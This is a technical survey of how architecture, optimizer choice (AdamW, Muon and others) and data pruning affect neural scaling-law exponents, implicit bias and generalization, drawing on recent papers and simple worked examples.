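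### Small differences in exponents

The exponents behind these results are 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for growth, a difference of about 5%. Gundlach and colleagues found a 4.5% difference between their old and new transformers and called it negligible. Taken at face value, however, 0.093 against 0.089 would increase the multiplier by a factor of 1.9 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOPs. The LSTM's exponent would increase it by a factor of more than 200. Chen and colleagues therefore report an improvement in the exponent where Gundlach and colleagues, with a difference of similar size, report no change. Both may be right about their own data, since Chen and colleagues covered a wider range and tuned more thoroughly, but Gundlach and colleagues' "scale-invariant" can only mean "too small to matter or to measure at this scale".

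Over a hundredfold range of compute, the 5% difference could arise artificially if the standard transformer's reducible loss were 2.6% too high at the largest compute budget and correct at the smallest. The standard errors of the fitted slopes are under 0.001, but they do not account for this kind of error.

Chen and colleagues tuned more carefully than most. They searched each design's hyperparameters separately, and scaling further settings with model size changed the multiplier by at most 3%, which corresponds to about 0.3% of the reducible loss. Their learning rates are less certain, because they fitted the rule for setting them on models of 210 to 330 million parameters and applied it to standard transformers of up to 1.8 billion. In their sweeps, a learning rate wrong by a factor of two raised the standard transformer's loss by 0.015 to 0.019 nats. Their published losses imply a reducible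 loss of roughly 1 nat at 10^20 FLOPs, so an increase that large only at the top of the range would account for more than half of the exponent difference. Nothing suggests that the rule was so far off, but nobody has checked it at those sizes.

Tuning changed their conclusions in both directions. Borrowed settings hid the boundary operator's exponent gain, although they raised its loss by only 0.0078 nats at the base size. When every design kept its own base settings at all sizes, the looped and growing models looked better against the standard transformer than they did under proper scaling. This was because the standard transformer needed the largest adjustments to its learning rate. All models, whatever their size, used batches of half a million tokens. The same fixed batch size distorted the Kaplan law, and it would distort this comparison too if some designs tolerate a small number of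 updates better than others.

Chen and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss on the standard transformer and used the same value for every other design. That choice doesn't affect the rise in the table's multipliers, which come from interpolating between measured losses. But the assumption matters when attributing the rise to a different exponent or projecting it to 10^25 FLOPs, since a design with the same exponent and a slightly lower irreducible loss would also show a rising multiplier.

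The 7.4-billion-parameter run is better evidence for the growth curve than for the gap between the curves, because the standard transformer's loss at that budget is only extrapolated. The miss of 0.03 also matters here, since a multiplier of 1.8 corresponds to a difference of only about 6% in reducible loss, or roughly 0.05 nats at that scale. If the standard transformer's loss were lower than forecast by a similar amount, the advantage would remain, but the test would not have shown that it grows.

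An experiment on the proposed cause gives better evidence that the effect is real. Chen and colleagues attribute the boundary operator's gain to depth that standard networks waste, and larger models waste more of it because they are deeper. If so, the exponent gain should disappear when models grow only in width. When they held the depth at 11 blocks, the operator gave a constant improvement, as predicted. Other variations fit this explanation less well. In networks twice as deep for their width, the operator's advantage stopped increasing with scale, although there should have been more wasted depth to recover. With a fixed number of blocks in the prelude and coda, the advantage rose at first and then declined.

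Repeating the comparison on a second web collection gave exponents of 0.1095 and 0.1146, almost the same gap. But the team reused its training recipes, so any tuning error would have carried over. The closest outside evidence the team cites is a concurrent study by Wang and colleagues, which also found compute savings that grow with scale, in transformers that combine looping with a mixture of experts. That study used proprietary data and a proprietary architecture, and it did not test the boundary operator or growth as Chen and colleagues define them. An independent group could test the main claim with fairly little compute by training both designs at 10^21 FLOPs and tuning the learning rate for each at that size.

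## Whether optimizers change scaling exponents

Chen and colleagues classify Muon, a 2024 optimizer that some laboratories now use instead of AdamW, as an improvement that lowers a scaling law's prefactor without changing its exponent. Forecasts depend on whether they are right, because nearly all published scaling laws come from models trained with Adam or AdamW. Two 2026 papers studied the question in models simple enough to analyze mathematically, and their conclusions appear to contradict each other.

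### From gradient to update

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix W, computed on a random batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is ordinary gradient descent with this G:

W ← W − ηG

The loss is usually much steeper in some directions than in others. The learning rate η must be small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction, so W moves very slowly along the shallow ones.

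Adam gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average M of the gradient and another, Q, of the squared gradient. AdamW also applies weight decay of strength λ:

M ← β1 M + (1 − β1) G

Q ← β2 Q + (1 − β2) G²

W ← W − η M/(√Q + ε) − ηλW

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The squaring, square root and division apply to each entry separately, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. But Adam treats the matrix as a list of separate numbers, so it cannot correct for a steep direction that involves many weights at once.

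Muon works on the whole matrix. Any matrix M factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each direction. Muon sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient to 1:

W ← W − η UVᵀ

An exact factorization at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and then repeats the following operation, usually five times:

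X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

*Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer in mixture-of-experts models, gives Muon's constants as 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. With these, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Muon trains only the hidden layers' matrices, and Adam usually trains the embeddings and the output layer. According to *Dion* (2025), Muon's extra arithmetic would in theory add 0.5% to a training run the size of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, although existing implementations repeat some of the work.

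Shampoo, an older optimizer, multiplies the gradient G on both sides by inverse roots of running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. If those averages contain only the current gradient, the result is again UVᵀ. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinate system that Shampoo's averages define.

### Loss against model size at a fixed number of steps

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) argues that preconditioning raises the scaling exponent. Ramani and Jain used random-feature regression, in which a network has N hidden units with fixed, random incoming weights. Training adjusts only the N outgoing weights to reproduce a fixed target function, so it amounts to linear regression. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and their variance along the i-th direction is i^(−(1+s)), so a larger spectral exponent s concentrates more of the variance in a few directions. Ramani and Jain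 put natural language at roughly s = 1.

They trained networks of 25 to 5,000 units with five optimizers on six data spectra, then fitted the loss as a power of the number of units, N, using only networks with at least 200 units. Three of the optimizers multiply the gradient by a fixed matrix built from F, the matrix of hidden-unit outputs on the training data. This fixed matrix is the inverse of FᵀF for the full natural gradient, the inverse square root of FᵀF for the stand-in for Muon, and the inverse square root of the diagonal of FᵀF for the stand-in for AdamW.

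| Optimizer | Exponent at s = 0.25 | Exponent at s = 1.0 | Exponent at s = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| AdamW stand-in | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Muon stand-in | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

The fifth optimizer, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, did no better than gradient descent, and its results were too noisy to estimate an exponent reliably.

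Ramani and Jain attribute the differences to how fast each optimizer learns each direction. After T steps of gradient descent, a fraction (1 − ηλ_i)^T of the error along direction i remains, where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the variance in that direction. The full natural gradient divides the gradient along each direction by λ_i, so the error shrinks equally fast in every direction. The Muon stand-in divides it by the square root of λ_i, which partly evens out the speeds. A larger network can represent more directions, but this lowers the loss only if the optimizer also has time to learn them.

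Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 1.5/λ_1. At s = 1, this leaves about exp(−3000/i²) of the error along direction i, which is almost nothing for the 20th direction and 93% for the 200th. Gradient descent therefore learns roughly the first 55 directions, however large the network is. The Muon stand-in leaves about exp(−3000/i) of the error, which is only 5% for the 1,000th direction.

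The comparison was uneven, however, because the full natural gradient took no training steps. Ramani and Jain computed its weights directly as the exact solution of the regression. Gradient descent would reach practically the same solution if it ran long enough, but after 2,000 steps, at s = 1 and with 5,000 units, its loss was still about 86% higher. They conclude that the limited number of training steps explains part of the measured advantage, but it can explain all of it. If the excess loss grows from nothing to 86% over the 25-fold range of sizes in the fit, it lowers gradient descent's exponent by log(1.86)/log(25) = 0.193, and the measured gap is 0.196. Gradient descent's losses also don't follow a power law very well, since a straight line on log-log axes explains only 81% of their variation at s = 1 and 25% at s = 2.

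Large language models are never fully trained either, so the effect could matter for them. But developers who make a language model 25 times larger also train it for more steps. If larger networks were given more steps, gradient descent's exponent would rise. It might still stay below the natural gradient's, because at s = 1 learning twice as many directions takes four times as many steps. The experiment did not test this.

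The stand-in also only loosely approximates Muon. The model's trainable weights form a single vector, which has only one singular value, so Muon itself would just rescale the gradient to a standard length.

### Best loss against data

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model of a language model's output layer. A single "student" matrix turns 32 input numbers into scores for 128 classes, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A fixed "teacher" matrix determines the correct class for each input. The student is trained on new examples at every step, so the amount of data D is the batch size times the number of steps.

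Because the teacher always names one class with certainty, the student can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, which it does by increasing the overall size (norm) of its weights. Lee and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

- The radial loss is what the student would still lose if its weights pointed in exactly the teacher's direction but kept their current norm. It falls in inverse proportion to the norm.
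- The tangential loss is the remainder, which comes from pointing in a slightly wrong direction. Training corrects the direction, but the randomness of the batches keeps disturbing it.

During a single run, the radial and tangential parts of the loss each fall as a power of the number of steps. Under SGD, the radial exponent a_r was 0.35 and the tangential exponent a_t was 0.33. Under Adam, a_r was 0.48 and a_t was 0.08. Adam increases the norm faster than SGD but hardly improves the direction, and its total loss follows no single power law.

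These differences disappear when the learning rate is tuned separately for each amount of data. A higher learning rate makes the norm grow faster but also adds more noise to the direction. For a fixed batch size, and ignoring a small feedback between the two parts, the theory gives

radial loss ∝ η^(−a_r) D^(−a_r)

tangential loss ∝ η^(2a_r) D^(−a_t)

Their sum is lowest when the tangential loss is half the radial loss. The best learning rate then satisfies η^(3a_r) ∝ D^(a_t − a_r), and substituting it into either line gives

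best loss ∝ D^(−(2a_r + a_t)/3)

The theory also predicts that 2a_r + a_t = 1, so the best loss falls as D^(−1/3). This sum rule comes from how the optimizer's update changes as the norm r grows. If the optimizer scales the update by r^q, the exponents are a_r = 1/(3 − q) and a_t = (1 − q)/(3 − q), which satisfy the rule for any q. SGD has q = 0, so both of its exponents should be 1/3. The theory doesn't predict q for other optimizers, but it does predict that a larger radial exponent a_r comes with a smaller tangential exponent a_t.

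The measured sums are 1.03 for SGD and 1.04 for Adam. Lee and colleagues also tested Muon, the sign-only method, and three optimizers between SGD and Adam, and all were close to the predicted line. The best loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both SGD and Adam. The exponent was within 2.5% of one third for six of the seven optimizers, and also for the sign-only method when the batch size was tuned as well. As predicted, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant for SGD and fell roughly as D^(−0.25) for Adam.

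The prefactor could still change a lot. Cosine and similar learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30% to 60% but left the exponent within 0.03 of one third, provided the peak rate stayed near the best constant rate. With an exponent of one third, lowering the loss by 30% has the same effect as training on 2.9 times as much data.

A one-layer model trained without weight decay is very different from a transformer. The argument requires the norm to grow without limit, and weight decay might interfere with that growth. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a different result for a language model with about 100 million parameters. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, up to 10 billion tokens, and loss fell with a steeper slope under Muon than under SGD. However, they list a single range of learning rates, from 0.000125 to 0.008, and SGD may need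 much higher ones, since its useful rates in the one-layer model were about a hundred times those of Adam. The comparison also leaves out AdamW, the optimizer that Muon would replace.

The two theoretical papers are compatible because they measure different quantities. Ramani and Jain varied model size with the number of steps fixed, while Lee and colleagues varied the amount of data with the model fixed, tuning for each amount. In the Chinchilla formula, the first result concerns the model-size exponent a, and the second concerns the data exponent b. The compute exponent ab/(a+b) depends on both, so neither result is enough to determine whether it changes.

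### Measured speedups in language models

As with architectures, a speedup that grows with scale would suggest a higher exponent. Ramani and Jain cite a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training compute, a nearly twofold speedup. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues first added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the size of its updates, then trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 5.7 trillion tokens.

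Much of this speedup may come from a poorly tuned baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that raising only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double training speed. They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately and compared them on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all used matrix preconditioners, but at 1.2 billion parameters their speedup over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

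Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute such declines to wrong settings for the larger models. They used the same model shapes and extended maximal update parametrization to the newer optimizers. In the hidden layers, Muon's learning rate should not fall with width as Adam's does, because its updates already have a standard size. Weight decay should fall with width for both. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues also lowered Muon's learning rate with width, as one would for Adam, its speedup at the largest size dropped below 1.1 times.

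Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from curves fitted to smaller ones, but confirmed the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. Small errors in Muon's settings could therefore have gone unnoticed, and such errors could explain the difference between a speedup of 1.4 and one of 1.1. By a rule of thumb from Qiu and colleagues, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute, so those two speedups differ by only about 1.2% in loss. Qiu and colleagues checked the settings of their larger models for all four optimizers, and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never helped. Their result is therefore the better guide to how Muon performs when well tuned.

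The speedup of 1.4 was constant, as it would be if the exponents were equal, although Ramani and Jain say it points in the same direction as their own findings. If data grew in proportion to model size, the runs covered about a 50-fold range of compute, and an exponent only 5% higher would have raised the speedup from 1.4 to about 1.7. Ramani and Jain suggest that real networks, unlike their model, learn features that even out the data's spectrum, which would leave less for the optimizer to correct. They propose training transformers with both optimizers on ordinary text and on data with a flattened spectrum, where Muon's advantage should shrink.

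Fitting the exponents directly has not given a clearer answer. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each optimizer separately. The fitted exponents for AdamW were 0.49 for model size and 0.38 for data, compared with 0.40 and 0.27 for Muon. Taken literally, these exponents would imply that Muon scales much worse, but its fitted loss floor was also lower, and very different combinations of constants matched the same runs almost equally well.

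Volkova and colleagues took the exponents and the loss floor from AdamW and let every other optimizer change only the effective amounts of data and parameters. Under this fit, Muon behaved as if it had 2.08 times as much data in one model family and 1.41 times in another, with almost no change in effective model size. The shared exponents matched the runs used for fitting less closely than separate exponents did, but they predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error. This is a good reason to distrust the separate exponents, but it does not show that the true exponents are equal, since the method assumes they are.

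*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fits a separate compute exponent for each optimizer and finds values near 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. Compared with AdamW, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute and the modified version 2.01 times less. Because the exponents are rounded to 0.05, they could still differ by 5%, the size of the difference that Chen and colleagues report for growing networks. The fit also has no loss floor.

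*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest comparison, using a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Both are mixtures of experts trained with about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Muon matched or beat AdamW on standard benchmarks, whereas Wen and colleagues' fit predicts that Muon would already do worse than AdamW on much smaller models. Because the two models used similar amounts of compute, they cannot show whether Muon's advantage grows with compute.

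Muon also kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Qiu and colleagues used batches of 0.12 million tokens and expect larger speedups with larger batches. Llama 3's largest model used batches of 16 million tokens. If laboratories increase the batch size along with the compute budget to finish training sooner, Muon's measured advantage will grow with scale, even if both optimizers have the same exponent when each uses its best batch size.

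## Optimizers and the kind of solution training finds

Two optimizers can reach the same loss but leave a network with different weights, which then give different answers on new inputs. Scaling laws do not capture this difference because they describe only the loss. Determining whether expectations about a model's behavior hold under a different optimizer therefore requires separate research into which solution each optimizer finds.

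### Many solutions and the margin

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples perfectly in infinitely many ways. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies the features x of an input by weights w and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of the sum w·x. When the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions of w can label every example correctly. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), some of these directions do well on new data and others do not. The usual logistic loss does not single one out, because increasing the weights along any of them brings the loss closer to zero. The direction training reaches depends on the optimizer's path.

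Theorems about this choice use the margin, which is the lowest score of any training example divided by the size of the weights:

margin(w) = min over examples of y(w·x) / ‖w‖

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The margin depends on how one measures the size of w. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of w, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest L2 margin. They assumed that some direction labels all the training data correctly, that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that the learning rate is small enough. The starting point does not matter. The reason is that an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so late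 in training nearly the whole gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores. For almost all datasets the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + a bounded remainder

where ŵ points in the direction of the largest L2 margin and t is the number of steps.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam without the stability constant ε in its denominator converges to the largest L∞ margin under a broad class of learning-rate schedules, provided each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the largest L2 margin instead when it processes one example per step.

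### An example with two features

Suppose the training set has one example with features (3, 1) and label +1, and another with features (−3, −1) and label −1. Any weights with 3w1 + w2 > 0 classify both correctly, but different weights maximize the two kinds of margin.

| Classifier | Weights | L2 margin | L∞ margin | Score of a new input (−1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest L2 margin | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.33 | −1 |
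| Largest L∞ margin | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 4.00 | +1 |

The classifiers put the new input in opposite classes. The L2 classifier gives the first feature three times the weight of the second because it was three times as large in training, while the L∞ classifier weights them equally. The L2 classifier is safer if the second feature is mostly noise, but the L∞ classifier makes better use of that feature if it is a reliable signal that happens to have small values.

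In this example, the two optimizers move in different directions from the first step. The gradient always lies along (3, 1), so gradient descent starting from zero never leaves that line, while Adam without ε always adds equal amounts to both weights. With more training examples, the direction of the weights usually shifts during training and approaches its limit slowly.

In practice Adam has a stability constant ε, which is 10^-8 by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this takes when the learning rate falls as 1/√t. Adam's steps become like those of gradient descent after a time that grows as the square of log(1/ε), when the L∞ margin is nearly as large as possible. Reaching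 a larger L2 margin than any L∞-optimal classifier has takes far longer, a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. In the two-feature example with the default ε and small steps, the prediction for the new input would flip from +1 to −1 only when the training loss had fallen to about 10^-28. Fan and Szepesvári note that such late changes can improve or worsen accuracy on new data long after the training error has reached zero.

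### Muon and networks with several layers

Muon would agree with gradient descent in the two-feature example, because it only rescales the gradient when the weights form a single vector. The difference appears when the weights form larger matrices. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, measure a network by the largest singular value in any of its weight matrices and prove that Muon tends towards a large margin in that norm. They also extend the L∞ result for Adam from linear classifiers to networks. Their assumptions are as follows:

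- The network's output changes smoothly with the weights, and multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c (homogeneity).
- There are two classes, and the optimizer follows the full gradient on a fixed training set, with a loss that has an exponential tail and no weight decay.
- The learning rate decays at a prescribed speed, but slowly enough that the total distance training could cover is unlimited.
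- Adam has no stability constant, and Muon sets the singular values to exactly 1.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin in the limit is positive.

The conclusion is weaker than for linear classifiers. The limit satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the largest margin, but a network can have many such points, and some have smaller margins than others. The result also doesn't cover networks with the common ReLU activation, which violate the smoothness assumption, or transformers, which are not homogeneous.

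Gronich and Vardi trained small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones until the loss reached 10^-8. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest L2 margin, Muon with the largest margin in its own norm, and Adam and a sign-only method with the largest L∞ margins. The same pattern appeared in ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover.

### When simple solutions help and when they hurt

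Margins give little information about what a network has learned, so other researchers have studied which features each optimizer's networks use. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a two-dimensional task in which one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The optimal boundary is bent. Two-layer networks trained with gradient descent learned a nearly straight boundary that uses only the horizontal position, while those trained with Adam learned a bent one close to the optimum.

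The proof covers a simplified version with unlimited data, a linear loss and Adam without momentum. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit gradually turns towards the horizontal axis. Adam without momentum uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a weak vertical gradient moves a unit as far as a strong horizontal one, and some units settle on the diagonals. The effect on accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points, or 0.6 when the clusters were closer together.

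The differences were much larger when the training data contained a shortcut. In one test, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colors at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. In another test, each image showed a car or a truck below a handwritten digit that matched the label 95% of the time. With the digit blacked out, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 21% with Adam and 2% with SGD. Both networks had relied heavily on the digit, but the one trained with Adam had learned more about the vehicles.

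In both tests the shortcut was also the easier feature to learn, so a preference for simple solutions was bound to hurt. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) looked for cases where such a preference helps. They started with deep linear networks, which stack several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Gradient descent learns the components of such a task one at a time, strongest first. Before each one it slows down near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss can still fall. Learning a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon avoids the saddle points and learns all components at the same speed, so a component takes time proportional to √s and the weakest are finished first. A component of strength 4 therefore takes a quarter as long as one of strength 1 under gradient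 descent, but twice as long under the simplified Muon.

They then tested the full Muon on images where a handwritten digit and the position of a single bright pixel both indicated the label. On test images where the two disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon did better. SGD learns the dominant feature first, whether that is the right feature or the shortcut, which probably explains why Vasudeva and colleagues saw SGD do so badly.

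Two further tasks had a hidden rule that the network could either learn or bypass by memorizing the training examples. In one, seven input formats and seven output formats shared a single simple mapping, and training covered only 14 of the 49 format pairs. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD handled the other 35. Its shared layer used four independent directions, the number that the mapping requires, while Muon's used many more. In the other task, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3. Steps of −2 were not in its training, but after training with SGD it handled them nearly as well as steps of +2, whereas after training with Muon it handled them poorly.

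These models are very small, and Dragutinović and colleagues built the tasks around a rule that sequential learning helps to find. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD, so Adam is the practical alternative to Muon for language models. To compare Muon with Adam on language models, they cite only a concurrent study by Yuxing Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-2 memorized more with Muon than with either Adam or SGD.

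### Evidence in Muon's favor

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results for Muon, using larger models and natural data. The researchers trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and two language models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, on filtered web text. They tested the models on damaged inputs, such as blurred or noisy images and text with typing errors. Muon gave the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly ahead on two of the four kinds of image damage in one classifier. Features learned with Muon also transferred to four new image tasks at least as well as those learned with the other optimizers. After fine-tuning on instructions, the language models trained with Muon did better than those trained with Adam, even though both were fine-tuned with Adam.

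The two teams tested different abilities. A damaged image still contains many clues to its class, so a network that has learned more of them is less affected by losing a few. In the counting task, the network had to treat several patterns as instances of one rule, so learning them separately was a mistake. Both teams found that Muon spreads what the network learns over more directions. Ruan and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a layer's activity uses, which averaged 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam in the smaller language model. They consider this spread a sign of rich features, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues interpret a similar spread in their format task as a sign of memorization. Effective rank alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right for a given model.

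Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, give another reason not to equate Muon with a weaker preference for simple solutions. In their analysis of deep linear networks, Muon learns weak components faster than gradient descent does, but it also reduces components that the data do not support to zero in finite time. Under gradient descent, these unsupported components shrink slowly.

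Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately, but they did not stop the models at the same loss. Muon usually reaches a lower loss on a given budget, and a better-trained language model should also cope better with typing errors. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from faster training rather than a different kind of solution. Their proof at equal loss covers only a one-layer classifier in which each class has one feature of its own and one that it shares with related classes. In that setting, Muon always has a larger average margin than Adam, and a larger one than gradient descent unless training continues to an extremely small loss.

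### Generalization theory built on SGD

Much of the theory of why networks generalize assumes gradient descent or SGD. One common argument is that gradient descent finds the largest L2 margin, and standard bounds guarantee that a classifier with a large margin generalizes well. The bounds hold whatever optimizer produced the classifier, but the claim that training makes the L2 margin large is specific to gradient descent. For Adam, the argument needs bounds in terms of the L∞ margin, which are most useful when many features each carry part of the signal.

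Another explanation is that the noise in SGD's small batches steers training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that these solutions generalize better. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes one way to make this precise. With small steps, SGD on average follows the gradient of a modified loss, which adds a penalty on the size of the mini-batch gradients. The penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. This description does not carry over to Adam, whose steps differ from the gradient even before any such correction.

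Flat minima may explain part of SGD's success on standard image benchmarks, but they are doubtful as a general explanation of why networks generalize. Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD when the test data differed from the training data, even though SGD had found flatter minima than Adam in a 2020 study they cite by Zhou and colleagues. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), who found that flatness can go along with better accuracy on data like the training data but may predict nothing, or even worse accuracy, when the data change. SGD's particular bias cannot be necessary for generalization, since large language models trained with AdamW also generalize.

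Test loss alone may not reveal that a different optimizer has produced a different solution. *Same Error, Different Function* reports that, in experiments on financial time series, models trained with different optimizers learned different functions even though their test losses were statistically indistinguishable. Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design optimizers for the properties of the solutions they produce, and stop judging them only by speed.

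### Does this apply to language models?

The margin theorems describe what happens as training continues forever and the loss goes to zero. Language models train for roughly one pass over their data and stop far from that limit. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 1.94, compared with 10^-8 in Gronich and Vardi's experiment. More training would not bring Chinchilla's loss near zero, because most of it is irreducible. Even on separable data, the distance to the largest-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The theorems also require the weights to grow without bound, which weight decay prevents.

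This is a sound objection to using the margin theorems as predictions about language models. A related result avoids part of it. As Gronich and Vardi recount, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW converges, the weights it reaches satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a bound on their L∞ norm. The L∞ norm therefore still matters with weight decay, and the loss need not reach zero. Like the margin theorems, though, this result describes only the end of training.

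Optimizers differ long before training reaches any limit. In the two-feature example, they led to different predictions for the new input after one step. Sabanayagam and Lucey distinguish the solution an optimizer finally selects from the order in which it learns components. In part of their analysis only one solution exists, so differences between optimizers are temporary. If training stops after a single pass over the data, those temporary differences are part of the result. The equal-loss theorem of Ruan and colleagues likewise concerns ordinary training and excludes the extremely small losses at which gradient descent might catch up.

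Measurements at equal loss are more convincing than either argument because they rule out one optimizer simply being further along in training. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks at the same training loss in controlled experiments. Most of the learning rate's effect disappeared, so the learning rate had mainly changed how far training had progressed. Changing how strongly an Adam-like optimizer rescales each weight's gradient still clearly changed which parts of the network received the largest updates. The tests on real data used image classifiers, not language models.

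For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), which compares versions of NanoChat, a small open-source chat model, pretrained with Muon and with Adam. The attention weights trained with Muon had a clearly higher stable rank, meaning that their strength was less concentrated in a few directions. Fine-tuning gave worse results when it used a different optimizer from pretraining, but restricting it to small low-rank changes (LoRA) reduced the gap. These findings do not require the model to be near a margin limit. They leave open whether the two pretrained models would behave differently on new inputs at the same loss.

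## Data pruning and quality filtering

The choice of training examples is also part of the recipe. Most scaling laws describe models trained on random samples from a large pool, and random sampling becomes wasteful once a network can predict most new examples. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that choosing examples well could make error fall faster than any power law. If so, data selection would matter more for scaling than any known change to the architecture or optimizer.

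### Diminishing returns from random examples

Their theory uses perceptrons, which are linear classifiers. A fixed teacher perceptron labels random N-dimensional inputs, and a student perceptron learns from P of them. The results depend on α = P/N, the number of examples per dimension. The student's test error ε is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180°.

Each labeled example rules out the students that would misclassify it. At first almost any example rules out many of them. Later the remaining students agree on most inputs and disagree only near the teacher's boundary, so the share of random inputs that are still informative is roughly proportional to ε. If each informative example removes a constant fraction of the error, then

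dε/dα = −kε², which gives ε ≈ 1/(kα)

This rough calculation agrees with the power law that Sorscher and colleagues quote for random examples, in which error falls as 1/α. If every example were informative, one factor of ε would disappear:

dε/dα = −kε, which gives ε ∝ exp(−kα)

In their exact calculation, the information gained from each randomly chosen example shrinks towards zero as 1/α, but with ideal selection it levels off at 1 nat (about 1.4 bits).

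### Keeping the hard examples

The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Train a "probe" student briefly on the whole pool.
2. Compute each example's margin under the probe. A small margin means that the example lies near the probe's boundary and is hard.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those examples alone.

Keeping hard examples helps only when the pool is large. With little data, the student has to learn the rough direction of the boundary, which easy examples supply, and training on hard examples alone works worse than training on random ones. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves a version of this result, in which keeping the easiest examples is optimal when examples are scarce relative to the number of dimensions, and a slight modification of keeping the hardest is optimal when they are plentiful.

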